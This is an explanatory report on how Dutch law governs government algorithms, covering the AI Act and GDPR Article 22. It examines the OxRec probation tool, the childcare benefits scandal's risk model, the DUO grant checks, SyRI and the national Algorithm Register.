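# Arnoud Engelfriet on government algorithms and their oversight in the Netherlands

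## Who Engelfriet is and which rules bind government algorithms

Arnoud Engelfriet is a Dutch computer scientist and IT lawyer who has blogged about technology law every working day since 2007. His field includes algorithms, which are sets of rules that a computer follows, whether a person wrote them or a machine learned them from data. Dutch public bodies use algorithms to calculate benefits, select applications for checks and estimate whether a suspect will reoffend. The question of which rules bind these systems became pressing in the Netherlands after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued parents for alleged fraud.

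Engelfriet has worked where computing and law meet since 1993. According to ICTRecht's staff page *Arnoud Engelfriet*, he spent ten years as intellectual property counsel at Royal Philips, qualified as a Dutch and European patent attorney, and lectures at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. He is Chief Knowledge Officer of ICTRecht, a Dutch legal consultancy, and leads its training academy. He also builds legal software. The Next Web's *All Articles By Arnoud Engelfriet* credits him with NDA Lynn, an AI that reads confidentiality agreements.

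ICTRecht sells advice and training on the laws that Engelfriet explains. He started its certified course for AI compliance officers (CAICO). ICTRecht's *Blogs about* lists articles on complying with the EU's AI Act alongside a report on the firm's "AI Pro Pack" event. The more systems the Act covers, the more organisations need such help, so he has a commercial interest in the Act applying broadly, whatever his opinion of it as a lawyer.

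His recent books are *ICT and Law*, *AI & Algorithms* and *The Annotated AI Act*. The last is a 450-page, article-by-article analysis of the Act, which the bookseller Wristers lists as a 2025 publication. It is the most relevant of the three to government algorithms because the Act places duties on public bodies. No dated text by him on a particular Dutch government algorithm was found, nor any statement of how he distinguishes AI from ordinary software. The interpretations of the law below come from ministers, regulators, law firms and scholars.

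### One benefit application, handled in different ways

In the simplest kind of government algorithm, a programmer turns the statute into code. For rent benefit, the code might refuse a tenant whose household income exceeds a limit and otherwise calculate the amount from the rent and income. People chose every step, and anyone with the file can repeat the calculation by hand.

Developers build a learned model from past applications, labelling each one according to whether officials later found an error in it. A statistical procedure then searches for the weights that best predict those labels from details in the files, such as household size or a recent change of income. No person decides how much each detail counts. The resulting formula might give the new tenant's application a 70% chance of error, and the agency then sends the file to an official for a check. Lawyers call this use risk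 profiling, which means scoring or selecting people for checks based on characteristics thought to predict error or fraud.

The AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, uses its own category, the "AI system". Article 3(1) defines this as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that may adapt after deployment and that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Inference is the main criterion. The *GenAI compliance FAQ* from the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) explains it as learning, reasoning or modelling that goes beyond processing data, and excludes systems that run purely on human-made rules. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) traces that exclusion to Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble. So the income calculation is not AI, however much it matters to the tenant, and the learned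 score very probably is.

An official might also draw up a scorecard from research on past errors, with one point for a recent move and two for a missing document. This case is harder because it falls between the two: the points are based on statistics, but a person set them. Perhaps because of such cases, Ministerie van BZK's *AI verordening Handreiking AI systemen* advises public bodies to list all their algorithms before asking which are AI systems and how risky they are.

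Systems that fall outside the AI Act are still subject to other laws. When the member of parliament Renske Leijten asked which rules apply to algorithms in local government, the interior minister listed human rights, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), equal treatment law and general administrative law (Leijten and Bruins Slot, 2022, *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*). These rules apply whether or not the software uses machine learning.

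### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal effects for a person or affect that person in a similarly significant way. State secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) described the rule to parliament in those terms. It also covers administrative decisions, according to *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018), an article in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*. If a computer refuses a tenant's application with no official involved, that decision is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies.

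The GDPR has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The third matters most for public bodies. Article 40 of the Dutch GDPR Implementation Act lifts the prohibition where an automated decision is necessary for a legal obligation or a task in the public interest, but not if the decision is based on profiling. The agency can therefore let a computer apply the income limit, but it would need a more specific statute to let the learned score refuse benefits by itself. *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* favours specific statutes in any case, because the legislature must then consider whether the algorithm is necessary and proportionate, and which safeguards it needs.

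Most disputes are about the word "solely". The prohibition does not apply if an official makes the decision after seeing the score, so an agency could be tempted to add an official who approves whatever the computer proposes. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its 2023 *Schufa* judgment, about a German company that sold credit scores to banks. In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, the legal scholar Çapkurt (2025) interprets the judgment to mean that whether a decision rests solely on profiling depends on how far the profile determines what its recipient does or fails to do. On this reading, an official's signature settles little. It matters whether the official would sometimes decide otherwise, and showing this requires evidence about how people work with the score.

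### The duty to give reasons

Under Article 3:46 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, an administrative decision must rest on sound reasons. This duty applies equally to decisions made by hand and by software.

The agency can easily meet this requirement with the hand-written rule. Its letter to the tenant states the income limit, the income on record and the provision that links them, and the tenant can contest each. If a model instead estimates a 70% chance of error, the agency has a reason to look at the file but has not identified an error in it. An official who refuses the benefit has to find a ground in the file itself, such as a rent contract that does not match the claim.

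However, the duty applies only to the decision on the benefit, and choosing a file for a check is ordinarily not a formal decision. A tenant whom the model selects year after year may therefore receive sound reasons for each outcome without ever learning why they keep being checked.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties and their dates

The AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans some practices and applies its strictest remaining duties to "high-risk" systems, most of which are listed by use in Annex III. The list includes AI systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it.

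Articles 8 to 15 contain the main requirements for such a system. Its makers must manage risks throughout its life, control the quality of the data, document the design and keep automatic logs. The system must come with usable instructions, allow effective human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure. For the rent benefit model, someone must therefore check whether the past applications in the training data resemble present ones, and whether officials found more errors in some groups only because they checked those groups more often.

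Article 27 also requires a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. The body must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also set out who will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including where people can complain. It then reports the result to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The Dutch government has its own questionnaire with a similar purpose, the human rights impact assessment known as IAMA.

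These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Benefits systems fall under Annex III, so the 2027 date applies to them.

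Systems already on the market by then have longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. A benefits model that first reaches the market in 2028 must therefore comply at once. One that was on the market before December 2027 has until August 2030 unless someone substantially modifies it, even if an agency only starts using it in 2028.

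### OxRec and the edge of the definition

All of this assumes that the software is an AI system. The first prominent Dutch dispute on that point concerns the probation service, which advises courts on suspects and convicted people. In February 2026 the Justice Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), which supervises the service, published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, an investigation of four tools that probation officers use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Officers use OxRec the most, more than 43,500 times a year.

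Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s that estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with an event over time. Each characteristic adds to or subtracts from a score. In the version for violent offences, being a woman lowers the score by 1.364 and drug abuse raises it by 0.4117. A formula converts the total into a percentage, and the software labels the risk of reoffending low, medium or high. When the researchers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people, it greatly overestimated reoffending. They scaled all predictions by a constant factor without retraining the model.

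The Inspectorate found three faults in the probation service's software that had existed since the tool was introduced in 2018. Its simulations suggested that about 21% of cases would have been placed in a different risk category, usually a higher one, if the tool had worked as intended. The Inspectorate did not examine how far these errors changed the advice or the sentences. It also found that the service had never carried out the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires, and that two of the inputs, neighbourhood score and income, probably stand in for ethnic origin or nationality.

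The AI Act bans predicting crime solely by profiling a person. The Inspectorate regards OxRec as high-risk rather than forbidden only because a probation officer makes the final estimate. Yet its evidence casts doubt on how independent that estimate is. Officers' estimates matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. The software displays its result immediately before asking for the officer's own judgement, and a training podcast compared an officer's unaided judgement to tossing a coin. Agreement alone proves little, since two sound methods should often agree, and some of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed said they could certainly depart from the tool. But officers cannot see which characteristics drove a score, which makes a bad score hard to recognise.

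The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning. That argument fails because, under the text of the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) adds that most machine learning systems now in use stay fixed after their developers train them.

It is less clear whether OxRec infers. The Inspectorate reasoned that the tool's developers used supervised machine learning, because they trained it on labelled examples of prisoners who did or did not reoffend. It relied on the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which the probation service also invoked. The guidelines exclude simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues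 doubt that OxRec is such a system, because no rule of thumb can reproduce a calculation that uses so many characteristics.

Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* lists another exclusion that looks more promising for the probation service. It covers systems that improve or accelerate traditional optimisation methods, with linear and logistic regression as examples. OxRec uses Cox regression, which is closely related. But it applies the finished regression to predict what a particular person will do, not to speed up an optimisation, and the Act's definition includes predictions among the outputs of an AI system.

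The objection that Bijlsma and colleagues take most seriously is about statistics in general. In a Cox regression, researchers choose the characteristics and how they combine, and the computer estimates only the weights. A neural network can find combinations by itself, for instance that young suspects with many convictions form a separate risk group. But this difference does not cleanly separate statistics from machine learning, because naive Bayes, a common technique in spam filters, also estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that both the Inspectorate's reading and a narrower one are defensible, and that the EU Court of Justice will have to choose between them because the guidelines are not binding.

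They are less persuaded by the Inspectorate's decision on the other three tools, which estimate the risk that male sex offenders will reoffend. These tools are scorecards on which an officer awards points for each answer and adds them up. The Inspectorate held that they are not AI because people devised the rules. Bijlsma and colleagues reply that the exception for human-made rules seems meant for software that sorts or filters records, whereas these points, like OxRec's weights, derive from statistical research. The rent benefit scorecard would raise the same difficulty.

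A wide reading could turn the Act into a regulation of statistics, covering credit scores and the ranking of job applicants by methods that organisations have used for decades. A narrow reading would leave out scores that can affect a person's liberty, in a field that the Act expressly lists as high-risk. For government algorithms, the narrow reading seems to be the bigger problem, because a public body could escape the Act by choosing an older technique with the same effect on the person. A benefits agency that scored tenants by regression would not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment, although Article 22 of the GDPR and the duty to give reasons would still apply.

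## Risk profiling and the lessons of the childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of their childcare costs, up to 96% for those on the lowest incomes. The tax authority pays in advance, calculates the final amount afterwards and reclaims any excess. From April 2013 to November 2019 it used a self-learning risk classification model to choose which applications officials should check. No published comment by Engelfriet on the resulting scandal has been found, so this section draws its lessons from other sources.

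### From application to score

The state secretary for finance described the model to parliament in a December 2021 letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators from past experience. The model compared them with examples of correct and incorrect applications and calculated which indicators, at which thresholds, best separated the two. Staff regularly added new examples, so the weights could change from month to month. Nobody established beforehand whether an indicator was related to the cause of errors.

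The model used its indicators in combination. For example, two people registered at an address might be a parent and a child, or two adults without children, which would be odd for a childcare claim. The model therefore linked the number of residents to the number of children. The ministry wrote that it could not tell how much any one indicator had raised a score, because removing one changed the effects of the others.

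Amnesty International's *Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes a simpler calculation. An application received points for each of dozens of risk factors, and the points were added up to give a risk score. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because with a plain sum anyone could see how much each factor contributed.

One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch received a higher score. This divided people by nationality, even if the model did not distinguish between other nationalities, so the government was wrong to tell Amnesty International that it did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already found in 2020 that the tax authority processed nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It could not establish whether the tax authority had also processed data on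 ethnicity, according to Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021).

### From score to debt

Officials received as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. They did not receive applications in which nothing had changed or that a colleague had recently checked. Low-scoring applications went through automatically.

The official asked the parent for evidence, such as proof of working hours or payments to the childcare provider. Amnesty reports that the authority also suspended advance payments as soon as the model selected a case. Until October 2019, officials applied the law as all or nothing. If a document was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, the authority could stop the whole benefit and reclaim what it had paid, which soon amounted to tens of thousands of euros.

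Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan, but the authority refused one if it attributed the debt to "intent or gross negligence". According to Amnesty, the authority applied this label without any check to parents it regarded as fraudsters if they received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000. The ministry conceded that staff had often used the label with too little evidence, or too quickly once a debt passed a certain amount. Some families fell below the subsistence level as a result.

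The authority also kept a watchlist of people whose every application went to an official, often for years, and it used the officials' conclusions to teach the model what an incorrect application looked like. Since an official could declare an entire claim incorrect over a small shortfall, the model probably learned from the authority's harshness as well as from parents' mistakes.

### Which harm came from the model

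*Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire* (Krott, 2023) puts a discriminatory algorithm at the centre of the affair. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people whom the tax authority wrongly regarded as deliberate fraudsters, under a policy built around a risk-detection algorithm. That number cannot be a count of the model's victims, because the authority also found people to check in other ways. A team called CAF investigated suspected fraud through intermediaries, usually childcare organisations, and selected the parents with database queries instead of the model. Another procedure picked out claims above a certain amount, and staff compiled the watchlist by hand.

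Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud report about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

Amnesty International calls risk profiling one error among several. It does not know how many people the model selected, because parents' files did not record how or why the system had picked them. Compensation figures do not reliably show that number either. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that people closely involved told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had received €30,000 or more without really being victims.

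The severity of the harm came mainly from the recovery rules and the fraud label, while the model helped determine who was exposed to them. If the authority had kept the model but recovered money proportionately, non-Dutch parents would still have faced more checks, but a missing signature would have taken some of their time and perhaps led to a small correction. If it had chosen files at random and kept its recovery rules, it would still have ruined families, though with less regard to nationality. The model and the recovery rules also compounded each other, because parents on low incomes received larger benefits and so owed more when an official rejected a claim.

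### What the official could see

The Ministerie van Financiën stressed that staff, not the model, always decided on entitlement. Amnesty International stressed that those staff did not learn why an application had scored high. Both statements can be true, and together they show that the human check offered little protection.

An official in this position can check the file against the law but cannot judge the selection. If the model chose a parent partly because they weren't Dutch, the file doesn't show it, and finding an unpaid contribution makes the choice look justified. A Dutch parent with the same unpaid contribution may receive the benefit automatically. The decisions can therefore be discriminatory as a whole even if each one follows the rules.

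One advantage of withholding the reasons is that an official who does not know that nationality raised the score cannot hold it against the parent. But the official still knows that the file is supposed to be risky and, without a reason to focus on, has to search all of it. Under an all-or-nothing rule, almost anything the official found was enough for the parent to lose the whole benefit.

In an interview published by the University of Amsterdam (2023), a researcher on AI in taxation argued that a person with authority to decide must also understand the system's "inner logic". This would be difficult if the model's operators could not isolate the effect of a single indicator. Even a well-informed caseworker sees one file at a time, so someone else has to examine the selections as a group.

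According to the trade magazine Computable, Aleid Wolfsen, the AP's chair, argued that judges should examine an algorithm's influence on a government decision even if the citizen does not ask them to, because discrimination before a decision almost always affects whether the decision is lawful. This would help with the gap in the duty to give reasons, which ordinarily does not cover the choice of whom to check. But the judge would first have to know that an algorithm was involved, and the parents' files did not show that.

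### Neutral characteristics and the DUO checks

A model can still discriminate indirectly after nationality is removed from it. This happens when a seemingly neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group without objective justification. *Praktijk versus typologie* gives the example of Rotterdam, where an algorithm for predicting welfare fraud singled out people with a limited command of Dutch, among others. Command of Dutch is often related to nationality.

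In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 10% of each group's applications contain an error. The agency checks every applicant who lives at an address with five or more residents. Such applicants are more common in group A, but within each group they make errors exactly as often as other applicants.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
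|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Applications checked | 400 | 100 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| People checked without an error | 360 | 90 |
| Share of all error-free applicants who were checked | 40% | 10% |

A person in group A who did everything right is four times as likely to face a check. The agency gains nothing from this, since 500 random checks would also have found about 50 errors. But its records now contain four times as many errors from group A, and an analyst who treated unchecked applications as correct would conclude that group A poses a greater risk.

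Something similar happened at DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive a higher grant, and DUO checked whether those receiving it really lived away from home. Algorithm Audit, an organisation that examined the system, found that DUO's risk profile used type of education, age and distance to the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents received higher risk scores. People had written these rules by hand, so the profile would probably fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

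According to Computable, DUO checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, partly on the basis of this score. At least 10,000 students with a migration background were caught this way. In 2023, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked questions citing a sizeable sample by Investico journalists, in which 97% of court cases about alleged fraud with this grant concerned students with a migration background. That figure covers only the students who went to court. The minister had already announced an investigation when the questions were asked.

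The AP found no substantiated objective justification for the criteria, although they were plausible. A student registered two streets from home can more easily pretend to have moved out than one registered in another city. DUO stopped using the profile in June 2023, and the government set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants. In later answers to the Tweede Kamer, the government acknowledged that selecting by type of education can discriminate indirectly, because unequal opportunities leave some groups over-represented in some kinds of education.

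The minister apologised for indirect discrimination. In a Tweede Kamer debate in March 2024, the MP Ergin asked what was indirect about it, given that in 2010 officials had discussed a further selection of non-Dutch people. Computable reports that the AP also spoke of direct discrimination. The problem was not limited to the score. A few months later, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Soepboer* (2024), the MP Soepboer asked about bias in the entire checking process. As in the childcare case, having people review cases before a sanction did not remove the bias.

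### SyRI, a system with its own statute

By then, a court had ruled against another Dutch profiling system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the government used to detect fraud. Parliament had given SyRI its own legal basis, but on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that this legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

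The court declared the SyRI legislation non-binding because it did not meet the conditions under which Article 8(2) ECHR allows a state to interfere with private life (Dommering 2020, *NJ 2020/386*). According to Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), in *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM*, the legislation fell short on the basic data protection principles of transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose for which an agency collected them) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary). It revealed nothing about the risk model, the indicators or the method of analysis, according to the case note *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*.

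The judgment was based on privacy rather than discrimination, but secrecy about the indicators would also have prevented outsiders from testing for discrimination. The judgment also shows that a specific statute does not make a profiling system lawful if the statute leaves citizens unable to find out how the system works.

### Is selection for a check a decision?

Many other selection tools have no statute of their own. They may need one because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects, and the Dutch exception for public tasks does not cover profiling. An agency therefore needs specific legislation if choosing a file for a check counts as such a decision and rests on a profile. Article 22 does not apply if the choice is only preparation for an official's decision.

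According to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Dutch lawmakers originally assumed that automated risk selection did not always involve profiling or automated decisions, and that it needed no specific legal basis when it did not. The childcare benefits scandal was among the developments that cast doubt on this. The finance ministry then consulted the state's lawyers about techniques for selecting which tax returns and benefit applications an official checks and which the computer settles alone. The central questions in the Landsadvocaat's *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024) were what "profiling" means and when a selection "significantly affects" someone.

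The AP's advice of October 2024 came close to the lawmakers' original assumption. According to the same study of selection tools, the advice was that an automated selection is not necessarily an automated decision. When it is, existing legislation allows it if it meets the conditions of Article 22 and the Dutch exception. The AP concluded that selection based on profiling needs no specific law if agencies observe certain safeguards.

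The AP's conclusion is in tension with the Dutch exception, which excludes decisions based on profiling. The conclusion works easily only for selections that fall outside Article 22, and the AP's five conditions would have to identify those. Çapkurt reads the *Schufa* judgment as making the actual influence of a profile decisive, and objects that the conditions do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling. The MP Van Nispen put this objection to the government in Tweede Kamer (2025). The government had earlier told another MP that the AP was not interpreting the law less strictly.

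Whether a selection significantly affects someone depends largely on its consequences. One extra question about a tax return hardly does. In the childcare benefits system, according to Amnesty, selection suspended payments that families relied on, before any official had found an error. It is difficult to call that mere preparation for an official's decision, and the later decision does not undo the weeks without money. A single rule for all selections would be too strict for the tax return or too lenient for the childcare benefit.

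The argument continued in 2026. *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026) contains the criticism that the law sets too few limits on profiling, and that agencies present profiling as a technical choice when it is really a choice about how the government treats citizens. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and concludes from more than ten years of research that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations in law enforcement, social security and migration policy.

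### A standard test for discrimination

Some members of parliament would rather test profiling than abandon it. Bamenga and Stultiens (2024) responded to the DUO affair with a motion, *Motie van de leden Bamenga en Stultiens*, that proposed regular tests as a condition for using selection algorithms in fraud detection. A bill by Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, would create a general framework for such tests, with a qualitative and a quantitative part and a prescribed method. Its sponsors accept that risk profiling can make social provision more effective and affordable, provided that the government treats equal cases equally.

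Without a standard method, an agency could choose the measure that makes its system look best. In the invented example, 10% of checks in each group find an error. An agency that reported only this hit rate could call its profile even-handed, although error-free people in group A face four times as many checks as those in group B. A law could require the agency to publish both figures.

Researchers use "group fairness" to mean that a measure, such as the share of people checked, is equal across groups. The agency could achieve this by checking another 300 people from group B at random. It would then have checked 400 people in each group, including 40% of those without errors. But it would still be using the useless criterion, 270 more people would have been checked needlessly, and selecting them by group may itself be discrimination. Dropping the criterion would be better, but either solution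 would pass a test that required only equal percentages.

Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) discusses the limits of quantitative methods in TU/e's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), which she wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She examines how far group fairness overlaps with the legal test for discrimination, and she distinguishes preventing discrimination from the "classical approach" of treating fairness as an optimisation problem. The legal test includes whether a difference is justified, which cannot be determined from a percentage. If large households made errors 15% of the time instead of 10%, somebody would still have to decide whether the extra errors found were worth the unequal burden.

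Rathenau Instituut's *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. People can reasonably disagree about when the law permits a distinction, and even good detection methods cannot completely rule out indirect discrimination by a learning system. An agency may also lack the data needed to test for it. Algorithm Audit could not say whether DUO's profile discriminated indirectly until it had figures on students' migration background from Statistics Netherlands.

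Measurement is still necessary. DUO used its profile for years without a careful evaluation, and even a crude comparison of groups could have revealed a problem. The bill's qualitative part could then be used to examine why a criterion is included at all and who is harmed by it. *AI in the public sector*, from ICTRecht, the firm where Engelfriet works, likewise advises public bodies to map the broader groups whose rights a system may affect, as well as the people whose data it processes. The tax authority had made no such assessment before it introduced the childcare model, and the indicator "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" would have been conspicuous even without statistics.

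## The national Algorithm Register

After the childcare benefits scandal, the MP Klaver introduced a motion asking the government to set up a public register of algorithms. On 21 December 2022, the interior ministry opened the Algorithm Register, a website where Dutch public bodies describe algorithms they use. People can learn from an entry at least that an algorithm exists, which parents in the scandal could not have learned from their own files. There is no known text by Engelfriet about the register.

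### How an entry comes about

Each public body decides which of its algorithms to register. In the letter announcing the register's launch, Ministerie van BZK (2022) made organisations responsible for their own entries, including their quality. Ministerie van Financiën (2025) told parliament that an organisation first lists all its algorithms and then works out which ones belong in the register, giving priority to those with the most impact. The organisation then drafts, checks and publishes the descriptions.

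The selection follows four categories that the Ministerie van Financiën set out in its planning. Category A covers high-risk AI systems as the AI Act defines them, and category B covers other algorithms that affect people or organisations. Category C is for algorithms that a body publishes for another reason. Category D is for exceptions, which can apply to criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence work.

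According to the Algorithm Register's *About algorithms* page, impactful algorithms include those that have legal consequences for people or lead the government to classify people. This covers both software that looks for fraud and software that finds people who may be entitled to help. An impactful algorithm does not have to be AI, so DUO's risk profile for student grants would have qualified.

Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) passes on researchers' warning that agencies may not recognise all their risk-selection tools as such. Officials find it hard to tell ordinary selection from selection by profile. They might, for example, see a program that decides which files to open first as workload planning.

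An entry has fields for the algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses and a contact address. In answers to parliamentary questions, state secretary Van Huffelen said that organisations can use a field on technical operation to explain how the algorithm works and link to its source code (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023). They can also tick a box to indicate that they have assessed the algorithm's effect on data protection or human rights. In September 2025, almost three years after the register's launch, the ministry reported that it had asked the government's own audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries (Ministerie van BZK, 2025).

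### What a person selected for a check could learn

The Judicial Information Service, Justid, opened its own algorithm register in 2023. One of its algorithms works with the SKDB, a criminal justice database, and refers the case to an employee if someone's identity is in doubt. In Security Delta's *Judicial Information Service (Justid) Opens Algorithm Register*, staff explain that the register begins with the task and the reason for using an algorithm, and then covers more detailed questions. Justid asked Open State Foundation (2023), which is independent of the government, to analyse its first two descriptions.

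Someone facing an identity check could learn from this that software can trigger one and that a person then looks at the case. They might also learn from the detailed answers what counts as doubt. But they can't learn from any general description whether the software flagged them in particular, or whether the flag was justified.

This limit matters more for benefits. Suppose the tax authority had registered its childcare model in 2013 and filled in every field honestly. A parent could have read that the model took Dutch citizenship into account. A lawyer or journalist could have asked about discrimination years earlier. But the parent would still not have known their own score, or whether they had come under scrutiny because of the model or because of the watchlist.

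Dekker-Abdulaziz and Azarkan raised a similar case, asking whether the register should show, for instance, that the foreign ministry's algorithm uses nationality in estimating the risk of a visa application. Van Huffelen agreed that the register should show which data algorithms use, particularly special categories of personal data, and pointed to the data field. But nationality is not one of the GDPR's special categories, and the field is useful only if the organisation fills it in.

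People may also struggle to connect a register entry with their own case. The agencies that took part in the study of risk selection said their decisions do not mention this method, though some are working on this. Interviewees said that agencies do not keep or share the selections. This protects people from a lasting label, but it may leave them unable to find out later why an official checked them.

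A sentence in the decision letter saying that an algorithm was used would probably help the person concerned more than a longer entry on a website they have never heard of. In ICTU's user study for the interior ministry, *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), eight of the 50 interviewees wanted decision letters to mention the algorithms that had contributed to the decision. Members of the senate, the Eerste Kamer, have pointed to French law, which requires public bodies to tell people when they base a decision on an algorithm.

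### How much is missing

The register opened with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations and had only 123 by July 2023. The municipal news site Gemeente.nu (2024) counted 291 in mid-February 2024. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 in July 2025, 1,421 in April 2026 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026. The total rose fastest in December 2025, by 81, when ministries faced a deadline for their high-risk systems. From January to May 2026 it rose by 20 to 34 a month.

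Participation is uneven. Amsterdam has 69 entries, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. Maastricht and Dordrecht have joined without publishing anything, and Gouda has not joined. The small municipality of Asten lists 13 algorithms, more than twice as many as the city of Eindhoven. Asten is unlikely to use more algorithms than Eindhoven, so the counts probably reflect how diligently a municipality reports more than how many algorithms it uses.

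Working out how many algorithms are missing from the register requires a count from another source. A motion by Van Baarle and Kathmann (2023) used figures from the Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance. Ministries had reported 86 algorithms to the Court for an investigation, but the register contained only 28. The comparison is limited but fairly reliable, because officials had already identified those 86 algorithms.

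Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), written with the organisation The Green Land, gives a much lower figure, estimating that the register contained 1.8% of Dutch public bodies' impactful algorithms on 2 December 2024. The register had 610 algorithms that day, of which 286 were in the impactful category. The estimated total of 16,000 assumes that each of 1,600 public bodies has ten impactful algorithms on average, an estimate by the developers of the IAMA, the government's human rights questionnaire.

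The calculation leaves out 25 registered high-risk AI systems, which the 16,000 is meant to include. Adding them raises the share to 1.9%. The estimated average of ten affects the share far more. The same developers put small municipalities at about five, large ones at about 20 and agencies that carry out policy at up to 30, but nobody has counted. If the true average were five, the share would double to almost 4%, and the register would still be missing most impactful algorithms. Even if all 1,450 entries in June 2026 were impactful, they would make up only 9% of the estimated 16,000.

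The Court of Audit arrived at a figure of 5% in 2024. Open State Foundation presents this as a percentage of algorithms, but the senators presented it as a percentage of high-risk systems.

Existing entries also have gaps. According to their entries, 127 of the 610 algorithms had a data protection assessment and 15 had an IAMA, but the register included none of these assessments. Open State Foundation and The Green Land therefore proposed a five-star model for transparent algorithms, developed through expert interviews and a citizens' panel. The model gives public bodies practical steps for making an algorithm more transparent, and is meant to let citizens, journalists and researchers check the algorithm and contribute ideas. A graded model has an advantage over counting entries because a public body gets no further credit for publishing an entry with empty fields.

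### Registration remains voluntary

Before the register opened, the Tweede Kamer had asked for compulsory registration in a motion by the MP Dassen. Van Huffelen replied at the launch that registration would become compulsory in 2024 at the earliest, and that the form of the duty would depend partly on the AI Act. A motion by Van Baarle and Kathmann proposed a duty to register all high-risk algorithms by the end of 2023, whatever happened to the Act.

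The government relied on targets instead. In July 2023 Van Huffelen aimed to have every algorithm that met the definition of high-risk AI registered in 2025. By August 2025, central government organisations had agreed to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of the year, according to the government's reply in Eerste Kamer (2025). The agreement did not cover municipalities, which had supplied about 70% of the register's entries by late 2024. Other impactful algorithms had separate schedules, and the Ministerie van Economische Zaken had a target of March 2026 for registering the ones it had identified.

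It is hard to tell whether ministries kept the promise. When the MPs asked in 2023 how many high-risk algorithms central government used, Van Huffelen answered that there was no overview and the register would have to provide one. So the register was supposed to supply the number needed to judge whether it was complete. The Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei had no entries when it reported to parliament in 2025, which could mean that it used few algorithms or that it had not found them yet.

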